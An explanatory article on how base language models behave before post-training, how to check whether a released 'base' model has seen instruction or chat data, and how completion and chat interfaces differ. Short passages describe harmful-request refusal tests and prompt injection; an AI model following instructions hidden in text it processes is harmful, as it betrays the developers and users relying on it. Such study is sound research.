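# How base language models behave before fine-tuning

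## What a base model is and how it responds to a prompt

A base language model is a neural network that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, but have not yet trained to act as an assistant. Developers call this first stage pretraining. Today's chat assistants begin as base models and acquire their manner of answering in a later stage, called post-training. Before post-training, the model continues whatever a person types as if it were the beginning of a document. It may follow a question with an answer, if an answer would probably come next in the document, or with another question.

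OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares how two of the company's models responded to the same prompt, the text that a user supplies. The prompt asked the models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, wrote four more requests: to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". A page that opens with such a request could well be a worksheet, where one task usually follows another. The output doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the facts about the moon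 landing.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. At each position the network takes in all the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

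Here x₁ is the first token, T is the number of tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Paris" after some prompt, and 0.5 to a full stop after "Paris", the continuation "Paris." has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity known as the next-token loss:

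loss = −(1/T) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Each token of real text adds a penalty, which is larger when the network gave that token a lower probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one given 0.01. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, called the language modelling objective "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

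Minimizing the loss pushes the network towards the frequencies in its training documents, including how often people leave questions unanswered. Suppose a question appears 100 times in the training text and an answer comes next 30 times. A network that gives "an answer comes next" a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61 on that choice, while one that gives it 0.9, as a helpful assistant might, has an average penalty of 1.64.

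To generate text, a program runs the trained network on the prompt, picks one token according to the resulting probabilities (by rules the user can set), adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The program repeats this until it picks an end-of-document token or reaches a length limit. It does not revise earlier tokens. In this plain set-up, nothing marks where the user's text ends and the generated text begins, so each generated token becomes part of the prompt for the next.

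### A prompt as evidence about its source

Web pages, novels, exam papers and chat logs all go into pretraining, and the same sentence can have quite different sequels in each. So the prompt is useful to the prediction in two ways. It supplies the subject matter, and it is evidence about the source, meaning the kind of document and author that the text appears to come from. The rules of probability put these together:

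P(continuation | prompt) = sum over sources of P(source | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, source)

The first factor is the probability, given the prompt, that the text comes from a particular source. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the source is in the training text multiplied by how probable the prompt's exact wording is within that source. A kind of document that is rare on the web can therefore have most of the probability if the prompt's wording usually occurs in documents of that kind. The second factor is how probable the continuation would be if the text were known to come from that source.

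Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with nothing before or after it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Source | P(source given the prompt) | P(next line is an answer, given the source) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Forum thread | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Exercise sheet | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 |

An answer follows 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, the model continues with further questions, blank lines to write on, or other text found on such pages. This happens even if the model "knows" the capital, meaning that it would put nearly all its probability on "Paris" if the text made clear that an answer came next. Counting correct replies to the bare question would therefore mostly measure how often quiz lists print their answers on the next line.

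The same calculation shows why GPT-3 wrote four requests in a row. If the first line after the question is not an answer, that line becomes part of the prompt, and Bayes' rule raises the weight of the quiz list from 0.50 to 0.64 and lowers the weight of the forum thread from 0.30 to 0.13. If the chance of an answer within each source stays the same, the chance that the next line is an answer falls from 30% to 20%. An answer on the first line would instead have raised the forum thread's weight to 0.70. An early token chosen partly by chance can therefore determine what kind of document the model goes on to write.

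Ouyang and colleagues printed further GPT-3 outputs that fit this pattern. The last column below is an interpretation added after the fact.

| Prompt | What GPT-3 wrote next | A document it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| A request, in French, for a story about a frog travelling in time to ancient Greece | Three more story assignments in French | A sheet of writing exercises |
| A short function in computer code, with a question about the purpose of one list in it | Four options lettered A to D | A multiple-choice test |
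| An instruction to make a shopping list, followed by a recipe | The baking temperature and time | The recipe itself |
| A request for two bullet points, followed by an article on unemployment claims | More paragraphs of the article, including a quotation from an economist | The article itself |
| A news report on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with three numbered questions at the end | Three numbered answers, the first of them wrong | A reading-comprehension exercise |

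In the recipe and unemployment article examples, the instruction comes first, followed by a long stretch of ordinary prose, which GPT-3 continued. In the Ginsburg example, the numbered questions come last, and GPT-3 did what a user would have wanted, though with a mistake.

These samples show that the behaviour occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often. The researchers chose the French and code prompts to illustrate particular behaviours, and picked the other three from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks, although they did not select among the outputs. They did report that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. The same prompt therefore led to a list of options on some runs and an answer on others, as we would expect from a mixture of sources.

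### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives probabilities for any process in which documents come from different sources. A model outputs only the left-hand side and doesn't have to compute the sum, so it may contain nothing that resembles a list of weighted sources. Whoever uses the formula to explain an output also chooses the sources, and could count "forum thread" as one source or ten thousand. They could invent a source to fit almost any output after seeing it, so the formula explains an output only if they chose the sources beforehand.

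Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) did fix them in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their example, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Their equation is the one above, with "concept" in place of source and an integral in place of the sum. They assumed that every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. They also assumed that each concept has its own table of probabilities for those moves.

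In that setting, they proved that the right concept comes to dominate as examples accumulate. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes roughly as exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log of the probability the wrong concept gives an example divided by the probability the right one gives it. If r stays below zero, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. For example, if a wrong concept makes each example half as probable as the right one does, its relative weight falls to about a thousandth of its original value after ten examples. The result requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. The joins are unnatural because real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

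The researchers then built a small artificial dataset to these specifications and trained two kinds of network on it, Transformers (the design behind GPT-3) and the older LSTMs. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and both were more accurate when the examples were longer or more numerous. When the researchers altered the data, they found that the effect depended on the underlying concepts. This is good evidence that this kind of training data can produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the proof assumes that the network has fitted its training distribution exactly and because the web is far messier than a set of hidden Markov models. Larger networks also learned from the prompt better than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory can't explain because it deals only with the training distribution. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards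 Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) still listed how a model gets its concepts from the training text as a key challenge.

Whether anything inside a network corresponds to a source is a separate, empirical question. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer and represent properties of the agent likely to have written the text, such as beliefs and goals, and surveyed supporting findings. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument using a story generated by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too, and the story ends with David writing a lukewarm reference. They argued that to continue such a story well, a model must keep track of what each character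 wants and knows. This reasoning leads to the view that base models simulate the people in their training text, which goes further than the formula.

### The GPT-2 samples of 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full model at first and published samples of its output, along with the number of tries each had taken. It described the model as "chameleon-like" because the output took on the style and content of the prompt.

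The best known of OpenAI's samples starts from two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. On the tenth try, GPT-2 continued them as a news story with quotations from a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. After a sentence about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, it included the line "Scroll down for video" and a photo caption, as a tabloid's website would. The sample most like the moon landing example began as a homework assignment to describe the reasons for the US Civil War. GPT-2 continued with a byline, "By Donny Ferguson", which a pupil's answer would be unlikely to have, and then a rambling opinion column about the war.

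OpenAI reported seeing repetitive text, mistakes about how the world works (such as fires burning under water) and unnatural changes of topic. All three failures appear in the published samples. The unicorns have four horns. A rant against recycling names "packaging materials" four times in one sentence. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy breaks off after two paragraphs and becomes a reporter's account of an e-mail exchange about how his brain was rebuilt. The Kennedy and recycling samples each took 25 tries, and since OpenAI chose the samples by hand, ordinary output was presumably worse. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, OpenAI said the model produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time. It warned that the model could do poorly on highly technical material.

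### Post-training

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In InstructGPT, an early example with published details, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the results to GPT-3's by a wide margin. The reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), against 3,640 for GPT-3's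 pretraining. OpenAI inferred from this small share that post-training had mostly "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts alone. Marks and colleagues describe a similar practice in 2026, in which developers present the model with dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust its parameters to make helpful and accurate assistant turns more probable and harmful ones less so.

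## Telling whether a released model is really a base model

GPT-3 and InstructGPT were easy to tell apart because only InstructGPT had gone through post-training. Base and post-trained models are harder to tell apart today because many developers add instructions and machine-written text to the last part of pretraining, and the web has contained chatbot transcripts since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A model released as "base" may therefore answer questions directly, keep to a chat format or decline a harmful request, even though nobody has post-trained it. Anyone who uses such a model to study pretraining could wrongly attribute a habit to ordinary web text when it came from a small set of instruction data.

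### How assistant text gets into pretraining

Developers often divide pretraining into a long main phase on a broad mix of text and a shorter final phase, called mid-training or annealing, on a smaller, more selected mix. In the final phase, they usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the model's parameters. The selected mix may include textbooks, mathematics, solved exercises, and instructions with model answers. Both phases use the same loss formula, whether the text is a forum post or a conversation with an assistant.

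Alibaba's Qwen2 models, from 2024, are a clear case. Their developers wrote in the technical report that they put "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to filter the training text and write some of it. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), a study of refusals by base models, pointed to these passages. One added that the Qwen2 base models did about as well on standard tests as their fine-tuned versions.

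Removing text can have a similar effect. Google filtered the pretraining text of its Gemma 2 models to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 documents contain a harmful request, and that someone complies in 70, someone declines in 10, and neither happens in 20. If a filter deletes 60 of the 70 where someone complies, refusals rise from 10% of the documents to 25% of the remaining 40. A model trained on the filtered text would refuse more often, even though the developer added no refusals.

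Chatbot text can also get into the training data without the developer choosing to include it. People post their ChatGPT conversations on forums and in articles, and web crawlers collect those pages. The training data therefore now includes chat logs with AI assistants, and a prompt laid out as a conversation is strong evidence that the text is one of those logs.

The commenters disagreed about whether a model like Qwen2 still counts as a base model. One thought it did, because it had learned only by predicting the next token. Another agreed that it had been trained this way but objected that, with synthetic text and private instruction examples in its training data, it was no longer predicting the internet. The training objective can't settle the question, because InstructGPT's post-training also began with token prediction, as GPT-3 learned to imitate demonstrations. Asking which text a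 model learned from, and at which stage, is more useful than arguing over the label.

### Base models that refuse

Refusals are a good test case because researchers had commonly assumed they came from post-training alone. Kissane and colleagues compared three base models with the assistants built on them.

| Base model | Pretraining | Assistant version | How the researchers laid out a request to the base model |
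|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | After ChatGPT's release | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Qwen's own chat template, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into turns |
| Gemma 2 9B | After ChatGPT's release | Gemma 2 9B IT | Gemma's template, slightly altered to include the word "assistant" |
| LLaMA 1 7B | On web text from before ChatGPT's release | Vicuna 7B v1.1 | Plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels |

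Each model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models generated the most probable token at every step, and an output counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the assistants refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

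Kissane and colleagues got the 48% by always taking the most probable token, so a refusal that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives counted in full. The figure is therefore not the chance that a randomly sampled output would be a refusal. The score also missed refusals with unusual openings. They advised against reading much into the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a great deal.

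A later test, reported in the comments, used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a 2020 text collection called the Pile. With plain user and assistant labels, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's usual opening text, which introduces an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", it refused 100%, though many of these outputs claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to carry it out. The researchers had left this text out of the LLaMA 1 test because they feared it would influence the model. The opening text is evidence about who is speaking, and polite assistants in documents sometimes decline requests. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a character described as a "henchman".

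LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic. In Qwen and Gemma, Kissane and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals in both the base model and the assistant. Adding it to the base model produced more refusals, and removing it nearly stopped them. In the LLaMA 1 base model, adding such a pattern also produced more refusals, but removing it did not suppress them. The researchers concluded that post-training had strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, and had perhaps changed LLaMA 1 more deeply.

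The main objection in the comments was that Qwen and Gemma were not purely pretrained, which Kissane and colleagues added to their limitations, crediting a comment by Lawrence Chan. If so, those two models' refusals may come from instruction data, filtering or ChatGPT transcripts. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia also refused, so a model can learn to refuse without any text from ChatGPT. One commenter had first explained the refusals by filtering, but withdrew that comment because of LLaMA 1. The commenter still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text probably explained much of the eloquence of newer models' refusals. This view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it rests on very few models.

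Measuring how much each ingredient contributes would require training the same model several times and changing one thing each time: leaving out web pages from after November 2022, leaving out the instruction data, or switching off the safety filter. If the refusals stayed as frequent and as fluent in every version, ordinary human text would be enough to explain them. Comparing LLaMA 1 with Gemma 2 can't replace this experiment, because they also differ in size, date and general ability (LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction). A partial test that takes less compute is to give the same requests to two checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training), one from just before annealing and one from after it.

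### What current releases disclose

Developers now publish very different amounts of what such a test would need.

| Release | Available checkpoints | Disclosure about the training text | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | Before and after annealing, and many earlier ones | Main mix published; annealing mix still in preparation at release | Measuring what annealing changed |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | One, from the end of pretraining | Description by category | Measuring what later training adds |
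| OLMo 2 | From both phases | Main and mid-training mixes published | Tracing a habit to its training text |
| Pythia | Many, from a single pretraining run | Published, all from 2020 or earlier | A baseline without ChatGPT text |

Prelude 9B, the first model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium with EU funding, has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) dates the release to 3 December 2026 and says it includes the training-data summary required by the EU's AI Act. According to the model card that OpenEuroLLM published during training, the learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell during a final annealing phase, which covered the last 20%, or about 2 trillion tokens. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after annealing shows the effect of the whole phase, but can't separate the effect of the text from that of the falling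 learning rate. Until the annealing data is public, nobody outside the project can check it for instructions.

The checkpoint from before annealing was also trained partly on machine-generated text. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, gives a knowledge cutoff of the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. It also lists Nemotron-CC as a source, and LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, a comparison of pretraining datasets, describes the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC as a mix of real and synthetic data. Another source is MultiSynt/MT, a collection of machine translations. *Trillion-Token Multi-Parallel Pre-Training Data Translated Across 36 Languages* (2026) reports that MultiSynt/MT has 182 times as many tokens of Maltese as HPLT 3.0, which Prelude also uses. If the developers used the two collections in anything like those proportions, most of Prelude's Maltese training text is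 machine-translated.

OpenEuroLLM also writes that Prelude "has no refusal behaviour or conversational ability". The announcement offers this as a warning to users and gives no test result for it. A lack of post-training doesn't guarantee a lack of refusals, since LLaMA 1 and Pythia show refusals without it. The claim is therefore better read as a description of what the developers did than as a measurement of the model.

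Baidu draws the line earlier, at the end of pretraining. *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model with 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any one token, trained on 33.5 trillion tokens. Baidu released the weights (the trained parameters) from "before any mid- or post-training" as a "clean research baseline", which lets researchers compare methods of further training from the same starting point. But pretraining data can also include instruction-like text. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *百度文心开源发布 ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base 高效基座模型，总参数 280B*, listed synthetic question-and-answer data in the pretraining mix, including answers based on citations and questions that require several steps. A direct answer from this model could come from that data, without any mid-training.

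Even a fully documented base model can have instruction data in its training text. The Allen Institute for AI has published the mid-training mix for OLMo 2, which includes FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. With OLMo, though, a researcher who notices suspicious behavior can search the training text for examples of it.

### A checking procedure

The first thing to check is the data report. The words to look for are "instruction", "synthetic", "rephrased", "question-answer", "annealing" and "cooldown", along with the date of the newest web pages and any safety filter. A report that mentions instruction data settles whether the model was trained on it, but one that doesn't mention it may be incomplete. Labels are weaker evidence than the report. The model card for *MiniCPM5 1B* marks its base checkpoint "pre-training only", which rules out post-training but doesn't show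 what the pretraining data contained.

Even an honest report can be wrong, as with Soofi S, an open model from a German consortium. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the developers had put rephrased practice questions from 25 standard tests into the pretraining data to teach the model the test formats. Outsiders searched the public data and found that it also contained rephrased questions from the test set of GPQA, a science test. The developers' software had selected material labelled "train", and GPQA's test questions carry that label. The model's score on the affected questions had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, with no sudden jump to reveal the problem. Public training data is therefore worth searching, even when a description is available.

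The next test is to sample from an empty prompt. The user gives the model nothing, or only the token that marks the start of a document, and draws each token in proportion to its probability. Because no prompt favours one source, the outputs roughly reflect how often each kind of document occurs in training. A base model should produce a mix of web pages, code, forum posts and articles. If most outputs are conversations with an assistant, the model has probably had a lot of chat training. Rare material is easy to miss. If chat logs make up 1% of what the model generates, the user needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding a few doesn't show whether the developer added chat logs to the training data or a crawler picked them up.

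The third check is to ask a plain question, such as the earlier one about the capital of France, many times without a template. A base model should answer only some of the time. Even with 100 runs, a true answer rate of 30% will usually come out between about 21% and 39%, so a handful of runs is too few. An answer on every run, followed by an offer of further help and a clean stop, points to training on assistant text. The result doesn't distinguish mid-training from post-training, because both can teach this habit. Unfinished sentences such as "The capital of France is..." make poor test prompts, because a base model and an assistant could both write "Paris". OpenEuroLLM includes completions of such prompts with its checkpoints, but their purpose is to confirm that the checkpoints produce coherent text.

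If the software gives access to token probabilities, the user can measure how strongly the model expects chat markers. Put a question between the markers for a user's turn, then look at the position where the template would open the assistant's turn. Compare the probability of the assistant marker there with that of a reserved token, one that the vocabulary contains but the developer has never used:

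score = log P(assistant marker | user's turn) − log P(reserved token | user's turn)

If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.00000001, the score would be about 17.7 in natural logarithms, and the model would almost certainly have seen the template in training. A score near zero suggests that it hasn't. The prompt should contain only one turn, since a model can pick up a pattern from earlier turns. A marker's presence in the vocabulary doesn't show that the model was trained on it, because developers often reserve markers in advance.

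Kissane and colleagues came across a rough version of this contrast. The Qwen base model had no trouble with its own chat template, while Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own. This suggests only Qwen had seen its template during pretraining. Gemma may still have seen other instruction data, which a developer can write in any format. Plain labels such as "User:" are even less informative, since people wrote dialogues that way long before 2022.

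Asking the model who it is gives a less reliable clue. A base model may call itself ChatGPT because so many transcripts on the web do, so the answer doesn't prove that its developer trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. A correct and consistent answer can be stronger evidence. Prelude's training text ends in 2025 and it was released in December 2026, so it could hardly have learned from web pages to introduce itself as Prelude. If it did so without a hint in the prompt, someone had probably trained it to. This reasoning doesn't work for ERNIE, because Baidu had released earlier models under that name and people had written about them.

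A final check is to run the same prompts on a model whose training text predates ChatGPT, such as Pythia or LLaMA 1. If the older model shows the same habit, the habit can arise without ChatGPT text in the training data. If it doesn't, the older model may lack the relevant training text or may be too weak, as Pythia often was when it answered with nonsense. The prompts have to match exactly, because small differences can change the result. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests without Vicuna's opening text in the prompt and all of them with it, so a new base model that refused 60% would look suspicious only if its prompt had also left that text out.

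## Sending text through a completion interface or a chat interface

The text a model receives depends on the interface. A completion interface passes on the user's text unchanged, while a chat interface wraps it in further text that the user normally doesn't see. A user who wants to give two models the same prompt therefore has to know what each interface sends. OpenAI offered post-trained models through its completion interface for years, so a "completion model" is not always a base model, although people often treat the terms as synonyms.

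### What a completion interface passes on

OpenAI's first API let a developer's program send text to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) called the interface "text in, text out" because the program sends a prompt and the service returns a continuation. OpenAI's reference page for the interface, *Create completion*, lists the settings that a program could still send with the prompt in 2026.

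The service converts the prompt from a string of text to tokens. If the program omits the prompt, the service supplies the end-of-text token that separated documents in training, and the model writes as if starting a new document. This is one way to run the empty-prompt test described earlier.

The length limit is the maximum number of tokens the service will generate. It defaults to 16, roughly a dozen English words. The service stops generating when it reaches the limit, often in the middle of a sentence, because the model doesn't shorten its text to fit.

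A stop sequence is a string that ends generation as soon as it appears, without changing the model's probabilities. The program can specify up to four, and the service leaves them out of the text it returns. Suppose a model continues "What is the capital of France?" with a line break, "Paris.", another line break and "What is the capital of Spain?" If the stop sequence is "What", the user receives "Paris." and might conclude that the model answers questions and then stops. If the stop sequence is a line break, the user receives nothing, because the continuation starts with one.

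The response includes a reason for stopping, but the reason is "stop" whether the text ended naturally or reached a stop sequence. Anyone testing whether a model is a base model should therefore leave out stop sequences.

The program can also request the log probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, and of the token the service picked. One request then gives the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, which would otherwise take hundreds of samples to estimate. It doesn't give the probability of a whole answer, because the same first token, such as a line break, may begin either an answer or another question.

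The "best_of" setting can distort a test. With it, the service generates up to 20 continuations and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. This could help a product, but the result isn't a typical sample of what the model writes.

### What a chat interface adds

A chat interface takes a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The system role holds the developer's instructions, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. According to OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, a conversation typically starts with a system message, followed by alternating user and assistant messages, but developers don't have to follow this order.

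The model still receives a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that the service converts the messages into a raw format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). ChatML is a chat template, and Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* describes its parts. This table shows the question about France with a system message that asks for a one-sentence answer. The model receives all seven rows in order through the chat interface, but would receive only the fifth row through the completion interface.

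| Order | Text the model receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A start marker and the word "system" | The template |
| 2 | "Answer in one sentence." | The developer |
| 3 | An end marker | The template |
| 4 | A start marker and the word "user" | The template |
| 5 | "What is the capital of France?" | The user |
| 6 | An end marker | The template |
| 7 | A start marker and the word "assistant" | The template |

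The model then predicts the next token, as it would for any other text. In terms of the earlier formula, the seventh row is very strong evidence about the source, because a quiz list or an exercise sheet would hardly ever contain it. Nearly all the probability therefore goes to conversations in which an assistant is about to reply.

This works because OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these markers, as Microsoft notes. Each marker is a special token, a single vocabulary entry that software normally inserts and ordinary typing doesn't produce. A marker spelled out in ordinary characters becomes a different sequence of tokens, and the model may respond to it differently. Formatting mistakes are easy to make. For its open model gpt-oss, which uses a newer format called harmony, OpenAI recommends a library that formats the messages and converts them to tokens.

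The end marker also closes the assistant's own message, as the layout in PyTorch's *ChatMLFormat* shows. A model trained on many such conversations learns to predict the marker when a reply is complete, and the service stops generating there. The marker thus acts as a stop sequence, but only if the model has learned to produce it. If the software ignored the marker, the model would probably go on to write the user's next message.

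### How OpenAI moved from GPT-3 to chat

OpenAI changed the weights first and the format later.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Format | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | Opened its API in a private beta | Plain text | Base |
| January 2021 | Deployed an early InstructGPT as a beta | Plain text | Post-trained |
| 27 January 2022 | Announced InstructGPT as the default | Plain text | Post-trained |
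| November 2022 | Released ChatGPT | Chat | Post-trained |
| 1 March 2023 | Opened ChatGPT's model to developers | Chat | Post-trained |
| 6 July 2023 | Labelled the completion interface "legacy" | Plain text | Both kinds |
| 4 January 2024 | Replaced the original GPT-3 base models with davinci-002 and babbage-002 | Plain text | Base |
| 28 September 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of both replacements | Plain text | Base |

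The date in March 2023 comes from Willison (2023), a programmer's blog that linked to the announcement that day. The later dates are in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

InstructGPT is the clearest case of a change in weights alone, because customers used it through the same plain-text interface as GPT-3. OpenAI reported that its contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They still preferred InstructGPT even when GPT-3 was given a prompt prefix meant to put it in an "instruction-following mode".

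Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the result wasn't limited to people whose preferences the model had learned. Contractors also preferred it to FLAN and T0, two models fine-tuned mostly on academic language tasks. OpenAI concluded that such tasks don't fully represent what customers ask for.

The other results were more mixed. InstructGPT made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text, but Axios reported that it was no less biased than GPT-3. Training only on customers' tasks also made the model worse at some academic ones, a decline that OpenAI called an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced it by mixing a small fraction of GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage. The models that customers received in 2022 were updated versions, trained on the same feedback by a slightly different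 method, so the published comparisons don't describe them exactly.

### Separating the format from the weights

A user who switched from GPT-3 to ChatGPT's model in 2023 changed the format and the weights at once. Comparing all four combinations of format and weights helps show what each contributes.

| Text sent | Base weights | Post-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | GPT-3 followed the moon landing request with four more requests | InstructGPT explained the moon landing; Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request as part of a file |
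| Chat template | Qwen 1.5 handled its template; Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense | The usual way to use a chat assistant |

In the Claude example, Marks and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and several brackets, then wrote settings for Python 3.12.7 instead of a poem. The result reads like the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file that stores code together with its output. The order of the brackets suggests that the request was in the notebook's last cell, perhaps in a line of code that stored a prompt for a chatbot. Requests worded like this probably appear in many such files.

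This is a single sample, and Marks and colleagues don't report how often it happens. But they write that, in their experience, post-trained models' continuations outside a dialogue look very similar to base models'.

InstructGPT most likely answered plain text when Opus 4.6 didn't because the two models were trained differently. OpenAI post-trained InstructGPT on prompts that customers had typed into a completion interface, so it had learned to answer bare requests. Marks and colleagues write that post-training for today's assistants consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and an assistant. A bare request falls outside that pattern, so the model may revert to its pretraining behavior. OpenAI's reference page gives another example of a post-trained model answering plain text. Given the prompt "Say this is a test", gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model in the style of InstructGPT, returns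 "This is indeed a test".

Removing the template from an assistant doesn't turn it back into a base model, though. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant answering a question about dice, and tails meant writing code to work out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model still favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

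In another test, Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside a dialogue. The model changed the subject every time. Someone who studies an assistant without its chat template and treats the output as base-model text would therefore miss some effects of post-training.

In the reverse case, where a base model is given a chat template, whether the template helps depends on what the model saw in training, as the Qwen and Gemma results from Kissane and colleagues suggest. If the markers never appeared in training, the model hasn't learned what follows them, and the numbers that represent them may be close to their random starting values. The words "user" and "assistant" still carry some information, but unfamiliar tokens surround them. Even if the model writes a sensible reply, it may not produce the end marker, and then it will continue until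 it reaches the length limit.

If the software passes the markers as ordinary characters, a recent base model may do better, because programmers have published many examples of ChatML since 2023. A transcript with plain labels avoids the markers.

### What users gained and lost

In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* reported that the chat interface, then four months old, accounted for 97% of GPT use through its API. OpenAI had found that a more structured prompt often gave better results. Developers could keep their instructions in a system message, hold conversations over several turns and have the model call functions in their own programs. OpenAI also argued that chat lowers the risk of prompt injection because the format separates users' text from the developer's instructions. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model is only supposed to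 process. The chat format marks the separation with a few tokens, so it protects developers only as far as the model has learned to treat the two kinds of text differently.

The 97% is weak evidence that developers preferred the chat format. ChatGPT's model cost a tenth as much as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 models, and OpenAI called it the company's best model for many uses other than chat. Many developers would have switched for those reasons regardless of the interface.

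Users of the chat interface can't remove the template, so they have no direct way to give the model text that stops mid-sentence and have it continue the text as an unfinished document. At the time, the chat interface also lacked token probabilities. OpenAI said it was working to add them and to reduce the "chattiness" of replies.

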